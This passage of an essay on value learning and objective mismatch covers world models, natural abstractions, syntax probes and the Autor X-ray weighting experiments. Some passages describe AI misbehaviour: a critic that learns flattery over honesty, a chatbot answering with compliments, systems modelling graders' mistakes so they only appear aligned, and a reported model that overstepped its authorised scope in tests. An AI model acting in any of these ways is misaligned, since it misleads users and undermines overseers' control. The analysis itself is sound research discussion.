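A perfect world model therefore gives a perfect estimate. But suppose γ is 0.99 and every reward is between −1 and 1, so that total reward is between −100 and 100. With an extra log loss of just 0.001, the bound allows an error of up to 443. No two totals can differ by more than 200, so the bound guarantees nothing at that level of accuracy. A further term loosens the bound more when the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, as a newly learned policy is usually meant to. Wei and colleagues add that a model with limited capacity, or of the wrong form, may never reach zero error even with unlimited data.

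Lambert and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to situations close to an expert's path. This helped when there was little data, but made the results more variable when there was a lot. Focusing too narrowly on the path also hurt, because the agent couldn't recover when it strayed. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance. Wei and colleagues found 46 papers with remedies, many of which train the world model with the decision in mind.

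*World Models* (2026), a survey, still lists this problem as an open challenge. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) notes that many recent world models learn by minimising prediction error, though agents use them to choose actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the same mismatch in the practice of judging world models by how realistic their generated images and videos are.

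The closest parallel to the 99 dull days comes from *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), which studies game rules that a language model has written as a computer program. A program can leave out a rule that seldom applies, pass a check on sampled moves, and then lose games because that rule is missing. Its accuracy still looks high because it is right about nearly everything else. If the missing rule affects one move in 1,000, a check of 100 random moves has about a 90% chance of including no move that the rule affects.

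These results are about how the world works, and the experiments don't test whether they apply to values. The problem may well be worse for values, because the damage would be harder to notice. Lambert and colleagues could see that the reward had fallen from 176 to 98 because the task came with a reward function. Someone who trains a system to predict people has no such measure of how well it serves their values.

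*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) comes closer to the question of values by extending the idea of objective mismatch to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers using this method often assume that a reward model that trains well will also produce a better chatbot. That assumption can fail, as with the chatbot that learnt to answer with compliments.

The other line concerns models of human behaviour that engineers use to train robots. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) points out that engineers mostly judge these models by their resemblance to recorded behaviour, and that nobody has established whether robots learn most from the models that resemble it most closely. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments suggest that they may not, since the human model that best predicted single actions did not seem to produce the best assistants.

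## Do good predictors learn human values anyway?

The main reply to the underinvestment argument is that a good predictor will learn people's values even if nobody rewards it for doing so, because values help predict people. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this case in the essay *Alignment By Default*.

Wentworth first concedes that predictive power alone doesn't pick out human values. A computer model that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict whatever they did, and their values would be somewhere in it, just as they are in the people themselves. But an engineer who wanted a machine to act on those values wouldn't know where among the molecules to look. The engineer would also need what Wentworth calls the embedding, a description of which part of the model corresponds to the values.

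A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains trees without marking them as trees. Yet in some neural networks trained only to predict, researchers have found that one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Wentworth tries to explain why this happens for trees and to show that it should happen for values too.

### Summaries that carry information over distance

Most facts about a tree, such as the exact positions of its molecules, make no difference to anything far away, because noise wipes them out on the way. A few facts, such as its height and species, matter at a distance. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information that is relevant far away and doesn't depend much on what counts as "far". A system with unlimited computing power can do without such summaries, but a real system needs them because it can't track every molecule.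 Wentworth expects very different systems to settle on much the same summaries.

He thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Suppose a system has to predict what a woman orders in restaurants, which shoes she buys and what she does with a leather handbag from her aunt. It could learn each habit separately, but "she objects to killing animals" covers all three, as well as situations the system has never seen. Limited capacity then pushes the system towards learning her values, whereas according to the underinvestment argument it would lead the system to leave them out.

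How much capacity this saves depends on how much behaviour the value explains. Her objection to killing animals affects what she does every day. Her attitude to a risky operation may affect only one decision in her life, so a separate concept for it would save almost nothing. Wentworth's argument is therefore most convincing for values that people act on often, and training for accuracy already rewards a model for learning those. The argument helps with rare decisions only if they follow from something broader, as her feelings about the operation might follow from how she treats risk and independence in the rest of her life.

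Image classifiers show that a predictor can also learn the wrong summary. Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that standard networks rely on surface texture more than people do, so they may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that these networks learn from still photographs, while people see things move, and that their design favours repeating patterns. If so, the concepts a system learns depend on its data and design as well as on the world.

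### Why Wentworth's estimate is only about 10%

Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors ends up with a simple embedding of human values. He gave only about a 10% chance that this leads to an AI system that acts on those values, and perhaps half that in the long term.

The gap comes from the second stage of training, in which developers use feedback to teach the system what people want. This feedback is always a proxy, because graders make mistakes. Wentworth hopes that the easiest way for the system to score well will be to use the model of human values it already has. The feedback must be good enough to point to those values, but not so informative that the system also learns to predict the graders' mistakes. He warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. If the system does have such a model, he gives this stage a 10–20% chance of success, which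 makes the chance for the whole path 7–14%.

By a rough calculation, the window could be narrow. Suppose that graders depart from their own values in 10% of cases, and do so predictably. A system that predicts verdicts from the graders' values gives a probability of 90% to each verdict that fits those values, for an average log loss of 0.325. A system that models the graders themselves gives every actual verdict 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Suppose also that the model of the graders takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and that the system halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit. The model of the graders still becomes the more probable explanation after about 2,200 verdicts. If graders predictably depart from their values in only 1% of cases, and the model of them gives each verdict 99.9%, this takes about 12,600 verdicts. Better feedback widens the window, but developers often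 collect far more comparisons than this.

The graders' model wins here because it predicts better. So even if a system learns people's values from prediction at the first stage, prediction can lead it to act on something else at the second. Wentworth expects the most likely failure to be a system that only appears to do what people want. He adds that, without a sure way to check, people might not be able to tell whether the method had worked.

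### What Wentworth now claims

Wentworth has since narrowed the claim about values. He now thinks it at least 85% likely that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, and says the original essay did not make this distinction clear.

A system could, for example, learn what liberty is without learning how much weight any particular person gives it. People in many cultures share the concept, which is why they can argue about it, but they disagree about why liberty matters and how much equality or safety to give up for it. Wentworth gives wide differences between cultures as the main reason to doubt that values are a natural abstraction. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he also argues that what people value differs from what they call good, so a system might learn one concept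 without the other.

Supporters can make the more modest claim that language models could need a shorthand for what people value, even if no other kind of mind would. Almost any intelligent being would come up with the concept of a sphere, but only one that had encountered people would have a concept of the human body's shape. Values may be like the body's shape, and language models have encountered people through an enormous amount of text. But there may be several reasonable ways to describe what one person values, and several more to combine the values of many people, so a model might learn a different shorthand from the one its designers had in mind.

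Wentworth's best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about alignment, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to people, at least where it matters. The theory that might settle this is unfinished. According to *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research, Wentworth spent 2023 and 2024 mainly on "natural latents", a mathematical treatment of such summaries. He plans to test the mathematics on ordinary physical systems.

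### What happened to the parse trees

The question of whether prediction teaches a system the structure behind its data has a precedent in linguistics. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that language models built on such trees had performed worse than n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it. They cited this to support their warning about the 99 dull days.

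The tree-based models did worse because trees help only in unusual cases. In "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall are missing", a model that sees only "cabinet in the hall" may predict "is" instead of "are". Suppose that one word in 200 depends on a distant link like this, and that the tree raises the probability of the right word from 30% to 90%. That cuts the loss on those words by 1.1, but the average loss by only 0.0055. If the tree-based model's loss on the other words is 0.006 higher, its average loss is still higher.

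Large neural networks have since changed this picture. They learn to predict words without anyone giving them trees, and researchers can nevertheless read much of the tree from their internal activity. The usual tool is a structural probe. A network represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, and the probe is a linear transformation of these lists, which researchers choose so that:

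> squared distance between two transformed words ≈ number of links between them in the tree

In "The mouse quickly moves", "mouse" and "quickly" are each linked to "moves", so the squared distance from each to "moves" should be about 1, and the squared distance between "mouse" and "quickly" should be about 2. The researchers then join the words with the shortest possible set of links and compare the result with a linguist's tree.

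Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied probes of this kind to Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The probes found grammatical links far more accurately than the same procedure applied to the models' raw activity. Word predictability made little difference, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up familiar phrases.

But they did much worse on links between distant words. In simple sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. They also did poorly on deeply nested sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". For the deepest links in ordinary text, the probes did no better than the raw activity.

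So Steinhardt and Evans's example supports both sides. A flexible predictor learnt a lot of grammar that nobody had built in, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument. But the probes did worst on the long and nested links that Steinhardt and Evans had singled out as too rare to affect accuracy much. By analogy, a predictor might represent everyday values well and rare ones badly. The probes may be at fault, though, since a network could represent the difficult links in a form that a linear transformation can't read, and people also find such sentences hard.

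A network may not use a structure that a probe finds in it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models and found that the syntax extracted with probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar. Finding a concept of fairness in a chatbot with a probe would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot's answers depend on fairness.

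Diego-Simón and colleagues also had labels to work from, because people had already drawn the correct trees for the nearly 12,000 sentences used to fit the probes. A probe for values would need similar labels, which are hard to supply in cases like Bob's smoking.

### Do human-like concepts make values easier to learn?

If a predictor has the same concepts as people, it should need less feedback to learn what they value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They give the example of a household robot that steals some candy and is told off. It should learn from this that other thefts are wrong too, without committing each of them first. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

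In their simplest model, the robot has scores for two actions and has to predict the score of a third. If the third is equally similar to both:

> predicted score = similarity of the new action to the old ones × sum of the two old scores ÷ (1 + similarity of the old ones to each other)

Suppose that stealing candy and stealing a pen each score −2, and that people would rate their similarity at 0.8. People would also rate stealing a coat as 0.9 similar to each. A robot that gives the same ratings predicts 0.9 × −4 ÷ 1.8 = −2 for the coat. If it rates the coat theft as only 0.2 similar to each of the other two, it predicts −0.44 and may well take the coat. If it instead rates the candy and pen thefts as only 0.1 similar to each other, it treats them as separate pieces of evidence and predicts −3.3, which is too harsh but is the safer error. Wynn and colleagues show that, in general, misjudging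 how new actions relate to old ones does more harm than misjudging how the old ones relate to each other.

They then gave simulated agents a set of 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions drawn at random from the set and received a score for its choice. Its concepts were a fixed table of how similar each pair of actions was, and it had to learn only the scores. Agents whose tables were closer to people's judgements learnt faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. They also did better on actions they hadn't seen before. The results held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

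In the first, artificial version of the test, the researchers calculated the best agent's similarities directly from the scores it had to learn, so it was bound to do well. The later versions are more informative because they used similarity judgements from people and from language models. But the agents in those versions still learnt values from direct feedback about values. The experiments support the claim that good concepts help agents learn more from such feedback, and Wynn and colleagues call human-like concepts helpful but not sufficient.

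### Can language models predict moral judgements?

More recently, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi et al., 2025) tested the judgements of 20 language models directly against international surveys of what people consider morally acceptable. The best models' ratings correlated at about 0.90 with answers in the World Values Survey. On average, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but only 0.61 for others. The ratings therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in people's answers in the West and just over a third elsewhere, based on the squares of these two averages.

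A system that had learnt nothing about values would not reach a correlation as high as 0.90. But the correlation is for national averages, so a model could match them and still be wrong about many individuals. The models' training data may also have included published survey results. If the training text contained much less from non-Western countries, the underinvestment argument would lead us to expect the regional gap, although the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The gap also fits Wentworth's doubt about whether values are natural abstractions across cultures.

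A participant in *Dialogue*, a recent debate on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, proposes that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. Testing this would require cases where the good answer differs from common opinion, along with agreement about which answer is good. Surveys can't supply that agreement. In the Deep Value Benchmark, models followed a surface feature more often than a value, which is another reason for caution, though the benchmark tested older models.

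### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) built it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by further training Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the cover story or the task was changed, and the training made its internal activity match people's brain activity more closely.

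Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and other critics reply that Centaur can predict people without working as they do. In a test of short-term memory, people can usually repeat about seven digits, a limit that a model of human memory should share, but the critics found that Centaur could recall up to 256.

For value learning, it matters less whether Centaur thinks like a person than whether it separates what people want from the mistakes they make. Nothing in its training requires it to, because a correct prediction counts the same whether it captures a gambler's bias or what the gambler wants to win. A machine that acted on Centaur's predictions would therefore reproduce both. Centaur is strong evidence that one model can predict many kinds of choice, but most of the experiments involve small laboratory decisions,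 such as which of two slot machines to play, so it provides little evidence about the choices that matter most to people.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that if language models understand human values well, people should be more optimistic about alignment. On his reading, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected it to be very hard to write down a function that scores outcomes as people would. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, because when a user describes an outcome and asks whether it is good, the answer is usually about as sensible as a person's. Barnett claimed only that one part of the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, not that GPT-4 cares about human values.

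Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and several colleagues replied that the hard part had always been making a system act on its understanding of what people want. Any very capable system would have that understanding, they said, because it would need it to predict people. A fraudster can know exactly what his victims value and use that knowledge against them.

The historical record gives each side some support. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines then take this happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, even though it would realise that Hibbard hadn't meant this. But in 2008 he also wrote that the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category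 such as "good". If models can learn a good approximation to that category from text, this part of the problem looks easier than it did then.

A system's understanding of human values is useful to its designers only if it develops before the system becomes too powerful to correct. The system can then help to set its own goals, or those of a later system. Present language models are evidence that this understanding can come early enough, since they can discuss moral questions well while developers can still retrain them. Critics answer that people's values change on reflection, so even a model that predicts today's moral opinions may not fully understand what people mean by "good".

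Barnett's scoring function would also have to stay reliable when an AI system uses it as a goal. As with reward models, a search through millions of plans may find the ones that the function overrates.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A single case like this provides little evidence about the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it, because a system can overstep its limits by misunderstanding them or by ignoring them.

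### What feedback teaches a system to care about

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, describes how an AI could know human values without adopting them as a goal. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. An "actor" proposes a reply, a "model" predicts how the user will respond, and a "critic" scores the proposal. The chatbot sends replies that score well. People rate these replies, and training adjusts the critic to predict their ratings. The critic can use everything the model represents, including its estimates of what is true and what the user believes.

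The developers want the critic to value honesty, which means giving a low score to any reply that conflicts with the model's own beliefs. This is easy to learn, since the model probably already compares replies with its beliefs. But it probably also compares them with the user's beliefs, and a critic that relies on that comparison predicts users' ratings better. Suppose users are right about 90 questions out of 100 and mark down any reply they disagree with. An honest critic predicts 90 of the ratings correctly, while a critic that favours replies matching the user's beliefs predicts all 100. The two rules are about equally simple, so training favours the one that predicts the ratings better.

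In this example, the chatbot knows the truth and what the user believes, and its knowledge of people makes flattery possible. More accurate feedback would help. If other AI systems checked the facts for them, users might wrongly mark down only one reply in 100, but the critic would still gain a little by predicting that one. The essay also suggests reducing the risk by stopping the critic's training before it learns to predict the graders too well, or by keeping information about the graders and the training process out of the model.

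A reply to the essay explains why Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to the critic. Natural abstractions come from structure in the world, so they shape the part of a system that models the world. The critic models ratings, and a rating is a single number, with far less structure than an image or a page of text. The critic does have to work with the model's concepts, but it can use any of them, including honesty if the model has that concept, and the ratings determine which it uses.

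Another reader replies that many ratings together can carry a lot of information, especially when an intelligent judge gives reasons for them. A language model that judges answers by a rubric, as DeepSeek's does, can explicitly mark down flattery. This improves the feedback, but the critic still learns to predict the judge, including the judge's mistakes.

The critic in the essay's chatbot starts from nothing, whereas today's language models have no separate critic and have learnt from human text how people reason, including how decent people do. The essay suggests that this learning from human text is probably an important reason why current models mostly behave well, and that it may matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. If so, learning to predict people has given models human-like habits to start from, as well as knowledge. Nobody has established how long those habits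 last under further training.

The essay also considers having a system use its own model of people to predict how a person would judge a plan, and act on that prediction. This is a simpler target than teaching it to value friendship, beauty and everything else people care about, but the designers would still have to specify which judgements count. A system assisting Bob would need to go by what he endorses on reflection, not by his craving for a cigarette. The designers would also have to prevent it from changing what he wants into something easier to provide.

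## Is it better to predict first and apply values afterwards?

The second main reply to the underinvestment argument is that a system should first learn to forecast as well as it can, and its designers should apply values to the forecasts afterwards. According to the argument, ordinary training goes wrong because it ignores how much each error matters to people. An obvious remedy is to make serious errors count for more during training, but proponents of the reply think this can backfire.

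The main evidence comes from "Misaligned by Design", which Autor and colleagues released as a working paper in November 2025, before any peer review.

### Putting the cost of missed pneumonia into training

A patient may die if a doctor misses pneumonia on a chest X-ray, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad. An engineer can build this into training by weighting the log loss 99 times as heavily on X-rays that show pneumonia as on the others. This approach is popular and seems sensible. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), for example, reasons that performance should improve when the training objective matches the measure of success.

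Autor and colleagues tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or with none. They trained one neural network with the 99-to-1 weights and another with ordinary log loss. They then adjusted the second network's forecasts by multiplying the probability of pneumonia by 99 and rescaling, and judged both networks by the weighted loss. The network trained without the weights did better in all five runs, after every full pass through the training data.

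The researchers repeated the test with three other lung and heart conditions, and with two standard collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. In each collection, they gave the 99-to-1 weight to the class that was hardest for the network to classify, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

| Class given the extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Improvement |
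|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

These are averages over five runs. Except for infiltration, the worst run that applied the weights afterwards beat the best run that used them in training.

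The effect on final decisions was smaller. When the researchers scored each network's decisions instead of its probabilities, applying the weights afterwards raised the score from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.960 to 0.969 for maple trees. The score rose only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and it didn't change for enlarged hearts or infiltration. Three of the four researchers had found similarly small effects in earlier work, where the network only classified X-rays as showing pneumonia or not.

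The results support applying values late, but the adjustment can't be skipped. In the pneumonia test, ordinary training with no later adjustment did worse than weighted training.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things that training rewards, learning and choosing. Learning means finding whatever in an X-ray helps identify the patient's disease, and choosing means turning that information into an output. They use the distinction to analyse training and don't claim that the network works in two steps.

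The weights reward the right choices. If the X-ray really indicates a probability q of pneumonia, and the only alternative is no pneumonia, the output that minimises the weighted loss is:

> weighted forecast = 99 × q ÷ (99 × q + (1 − q))

| Probability indicated by the X-ray | Best output under the weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

But the same weights can reduce how much the network gains from learning. Suppose it can't tell the X-rays in some group apart and gives each a 50% chance of pneumonia. If it learnt to recognise a certain shadow, it could split them into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance and the other with 90%. Under ordinary log loss, this would cut the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33, a gain of 0.37. If pneumonia instead has a weight of 1.98 and its absence a weight of 0.02, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 and the average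 weight at 1. The network then outputs 99% for the whole group before it learns about the shadow, and learning about it cuts the loss only from 0.056 to 0.039. That gain of 0.017 is about a twentieth of the gain under ordinary log loss.

Multiplying all the weights by 20 wouldn't restore the incentive. Autor and colleagues point out that engineers would have to offset the change by making each training step smaller.

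The weights can also strengthen the incentive to learn a distinction. Suppose that learning about a fainter shadow would split a group with a 1% chance of pneumonia into equal groups with chances of 0.1% and 1.9%. The gain is 0.0050 under ordinary log loss and 0.0057 under the weights. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as treating someone without pneumonia, this distinction is also more useful than one between chances of 10% and 90%, because a doctor should treat the patient at either of those. So the weights direct training towards the distinctions that affect treatment, which seems to be what a designer would want.

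Explaining why the weighted network still did worse requires an assumption about how networks learn. Perhaps a network must learn the obvious signs of pneumonia before it can learn the faint ones, and the weights remove most of the reward for that first stage. Autor and colleagues say that weighted training might work best where the early learning is very easy. But their experiments compare the results of training and don't isolate the cause.

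Noise is another possible cause. Only about 0.3% of the training X-rays, roughly 200 images, show pneumonia. The weights give those images nearly a quarter of the total influence on training, so the network could learn accidental features of a few patients. Rarity can't explain the results for CIFAR, where every class is equally common, but the weights there give cats 92% of the influence and leave only 8% for the other nine classes.

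### Applying the costs afterwards

Once a system has a probability, applying the costs takes one line of arithmetic. Let a missed case cost 99 and needless treatment cost 1. At a probability q of pneumonia, treating has an expected cost of 1 − q, and not treating has an expected cost of 99 × q. The two are equal when q is 1%, so the doctor should treat whenever the probability exceeds 1%. In general:

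> treat if the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm)

At a probability of 3%, treating costs 0.97 on average and not treating costs 2.97. At 0.5%, treating costs 0.995 and not treating 0.495.

If a hospital later decides that a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, it can raise the threshold to 10% and keep the same network. According to Autor and colleagues, fairness studies have also repeatedly found it better to train a predictor without constraints and adjust its decisions afterwards.

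The method depends on accurate probabilities near the threshold, but log loss penalises errors there only slightly. If a patient's true chance of pneumonia is 2% and the network's estimate is 0.5%, the error adds only 0.013 to the expected log loss, but the patient goes untreated.

The probabilities also have to account for how common the disease is where doctors use them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore corrects each forecast for this before comparing it with the threshold. Suppose a network learnt from X-rays at a hospital where 10% of patients had pneumonia, and doctors now use it at a clinic where only 1% do. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both places, a forecast of 5% at the hospital corresponds to about 0.5% at the clinic, so the clinic shouldn't treat the patient.

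### When the model can't represent everything

Setting a threshold afterwards cannot recover a distinction that the system never learnt. The household assistant that could learn only one of a resident's preferences learnt about her drinks, not about operations. Even if its designers later decided that a wrong operation is a million times as bad as a wrong drink, the assistant still could not predict which operations she would accept.

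Decision-focused learning is meant to avoid this by training a model on the quality of the decisions its forecasts lead to. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a version for problems such as choosing a route from predicted travel times. For routes, their method scores a forecast by how much longer the chosen route actually takes than the fastest one.

For example, suppose one road to a hospital will take 20 minutes and another 25. The first forecast below is much more accurate, but an ambulance that relies on it would take the slower road.

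| Forecast for the two roads | Sum of squared errors | Road chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 23 minutes | 20 | Slower | 5 |
| 30 and 45 minutes | 500 | Faster | 0 |

The number of minutes lost is hard to train on, because it stays the same as the forecast changes, then jumps when the route changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute called SPO+. They tested it on simulated journeys through a grid with 40 roads. The models could represent only straight-line relationships between conditions, such as the weather, and travel times, while the true relationships ranged from straight to strongly curved. When the relationships were straight or nearly straight, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better if the data were noisy. As the relationships became more curved, SPO+ generally did best.

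A model can forecast badly and still lead to a good decision. Suppose demand at a bakery is 100 loaves on four days out of five and 200 on the fifth, with no way to tell which day is coming. An unsold loaf costs 1 and a missed sale costs 9. The baker wrongly models demand as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and training can change only its centre. Training to minimise log loss puts the centre at 120, the true average. The best number to bake under that model is 133 loaves, which costs 147 a day on average. Training to minimise cost instead moves the centre to 187 and the number baked to 200, which lowers the average cost to 80. This second model describes demand terribly, and the baker couldn't use it to plan how much flour to buy, but its errors happen to cancel out for this one decision at these costs.

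Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that forecasting first is better than training on the decision if the model can represent the truth and has enough data. Under those conditions, regret above any given size is no more likely with forecasting first, because fitting by log loss makes the most efficient use of the data. If the model can't represent the truth, training on the decision is better.

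Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether this reversal is abrupt or gradual. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) found in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that it is gradual. Forecasting first can still make very large losses less likely when the model is nearly right, while training for the decision does better when the model is clearly wrong.

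*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that whether weighting helps a classifier depends on a different factor, how distinct the classes are. In its mathematical model of retraining a network's last layer, weighting reduces the error rate of the worst-served class when the classes are only moderately distinct and increases it when they are very distinct. But the unweighted network in this comparison isn't adjusted afterwards, so the result doesn't test the method that worked for pneumonia.

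This is consistent with the X-ray results. Autor's two networks were large, flexible models learning about the same disease, whereas the assistant had too little capacity to learn about every subject, and ordinary training led it to learn about the wrong one.

### World models trained for expected return

Two lines of research apply the same idea to world models, as a remedy for objective mismatch. In both, "value" means expected return, the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, not what people value. The agent's designers supply the reward.

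Farahmand and colleagues introduced value-aware model learning in 2017. It judges a world model by its error in the expected value of the next state:

> value error = the difference between (sum of predicted probability × value) and (sum of true probability × value)

Suppose a robot rolling through a doorway ends up on the left of the hall 60% of the time, on the right 39%, and at the bottom of the stairs 1%. Either side of the hall is worth 10, and the bottom of the stairs is worth −100.

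| World model | Left | Right | Stairs | Extra log loss | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses left and right | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Underrates the stairs | 60.5% | 39.4% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.99 |

The model that underrates the stairs scores much better on log loss but worse on the value-aware measure. A perfect forecast has no value error, so the two measures conflict only when the model has to be wrong about something. The value-aware method also requires knowing what each state is worth, which an agent usually learns at the same time as its world model.

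Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two world models value equivalent if, for given sets of policies and value functions, both produce the same updated values when the agent looks one step ahead. A small model can therefore serve the agent's planning as well as the true model, even if its forecasts leave out most of what happens. But Grimm and colleagues also proved that adding policies and value functions can only reduce the number of models equivalent to the true one. If the sets include every possible policy and value function, only the true model remains.

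This matters if a system's values may change. If the hall's owner later puts a pale rug on the left side, a robot that never learnt to tell left from right has to learn about the hall again. A world model trained only to predict would already represent the two sides separately.

### Unknown costs and the wrong variable

The pneumonia test assumes that someone knows the costs and that the network forecasts the right thing. In value learning, both are in doubt.

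The researchers chose the 99-to-1 ratio themselves. In the lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2*, Autor (2026) describes how Chan, Gentzkow and Yu tried to infer the ratio from the decisions of 3,199 radiologists in 4.7 million cases. They estimated that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio raises the treatment threshold from 1% to 13%, so a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia would be treated under the 99-to-1 ratio but not under the radiologists' ratio.

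Finding the ratio was itself a problem of value learning, with the familiar difficulty that a preference and a mistake can produce the same behaviour. A radiologist may diagnose pneumonia often because she particularly fears missing it, or because she can't read X-rays well and is being cautious. If radiologists differed only in how much they feared missing it, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer cases. They actually missed more, so skill must vary too. To separate skill from preferences, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu assumed that each radiologist sets the best diagnostic threshold for her own skill and preferences. They also tried assuming instead that radiologists share the same preferences but may misjudge their own skill.

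Uncertainty about how harmful each kind of error is gives a reason to keep those judgments out of training. Suppose a hospital thinks a missed case is equally likely to be 99 or 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. It can treat the harm of a false alarm as fixed, average the two ratios to get about 53, and treat patients whose predicted risk is above 1.9%. If it learns more about the harms, it can change the threshold again. A network trained with the wrong ratio may not have learned distinctions that the right ratio requires.

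The second assumption is harder to repair. Even the X-ray network forecasts the computer-generated labels in its dataset rather than pneumonia itself, and if those labels are consistently wrong, no threshold will correct them. The gap is much wider with Bob the smoker. A system could forecast perfectly whether he will light a cigarette, and its designers could know exactly how bad it is to give him something he doesn't value or deny him something he does. They still couldn't apply that knowledge to the forecast, because it is about what he will do rather than what he values.

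Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* describes a similar gap in science. Biologists want to know which forces fold a protein, how it folds so fast, and what shape it ends up with. The AI system AlphaFold2 predicts only the shape, because its training rewarded accurate shapes and not explanations of how proteins fold. But Boge also cites evidence that AlphaFold2 may have learnt something about the energy of different shapes, even though its training didn't reward this. Researchers had to know what they were looking for before they could test for it, as with values inside a predictive model.

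Predicting first and applying values afterwards suits a model of the world better than a model of people. A robot can learn to predict that muddy wheels leave marks, and later use its owner's values to judge those marks. But when the system is still learning the owner's values, it doesn't yet have them to apply.

Even then, designers can give important subjects more weight without deciding the answers in advance. They can know that operations matter more than drinks without knowing which operations the resident would accept. If they collect more examples about operations, or give every forecast about operations the same extra weight, the best forecast for each operation is still the true probability. The 99-to-1 weights, by contrast, push the forecast towards one answer. Autor and colleagues didn't test weighting by subject. It would direct a limited model towards the decisions that matter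 most, but the designers would have to know which decisions those are, and they would still need examples that show what the resident wants.
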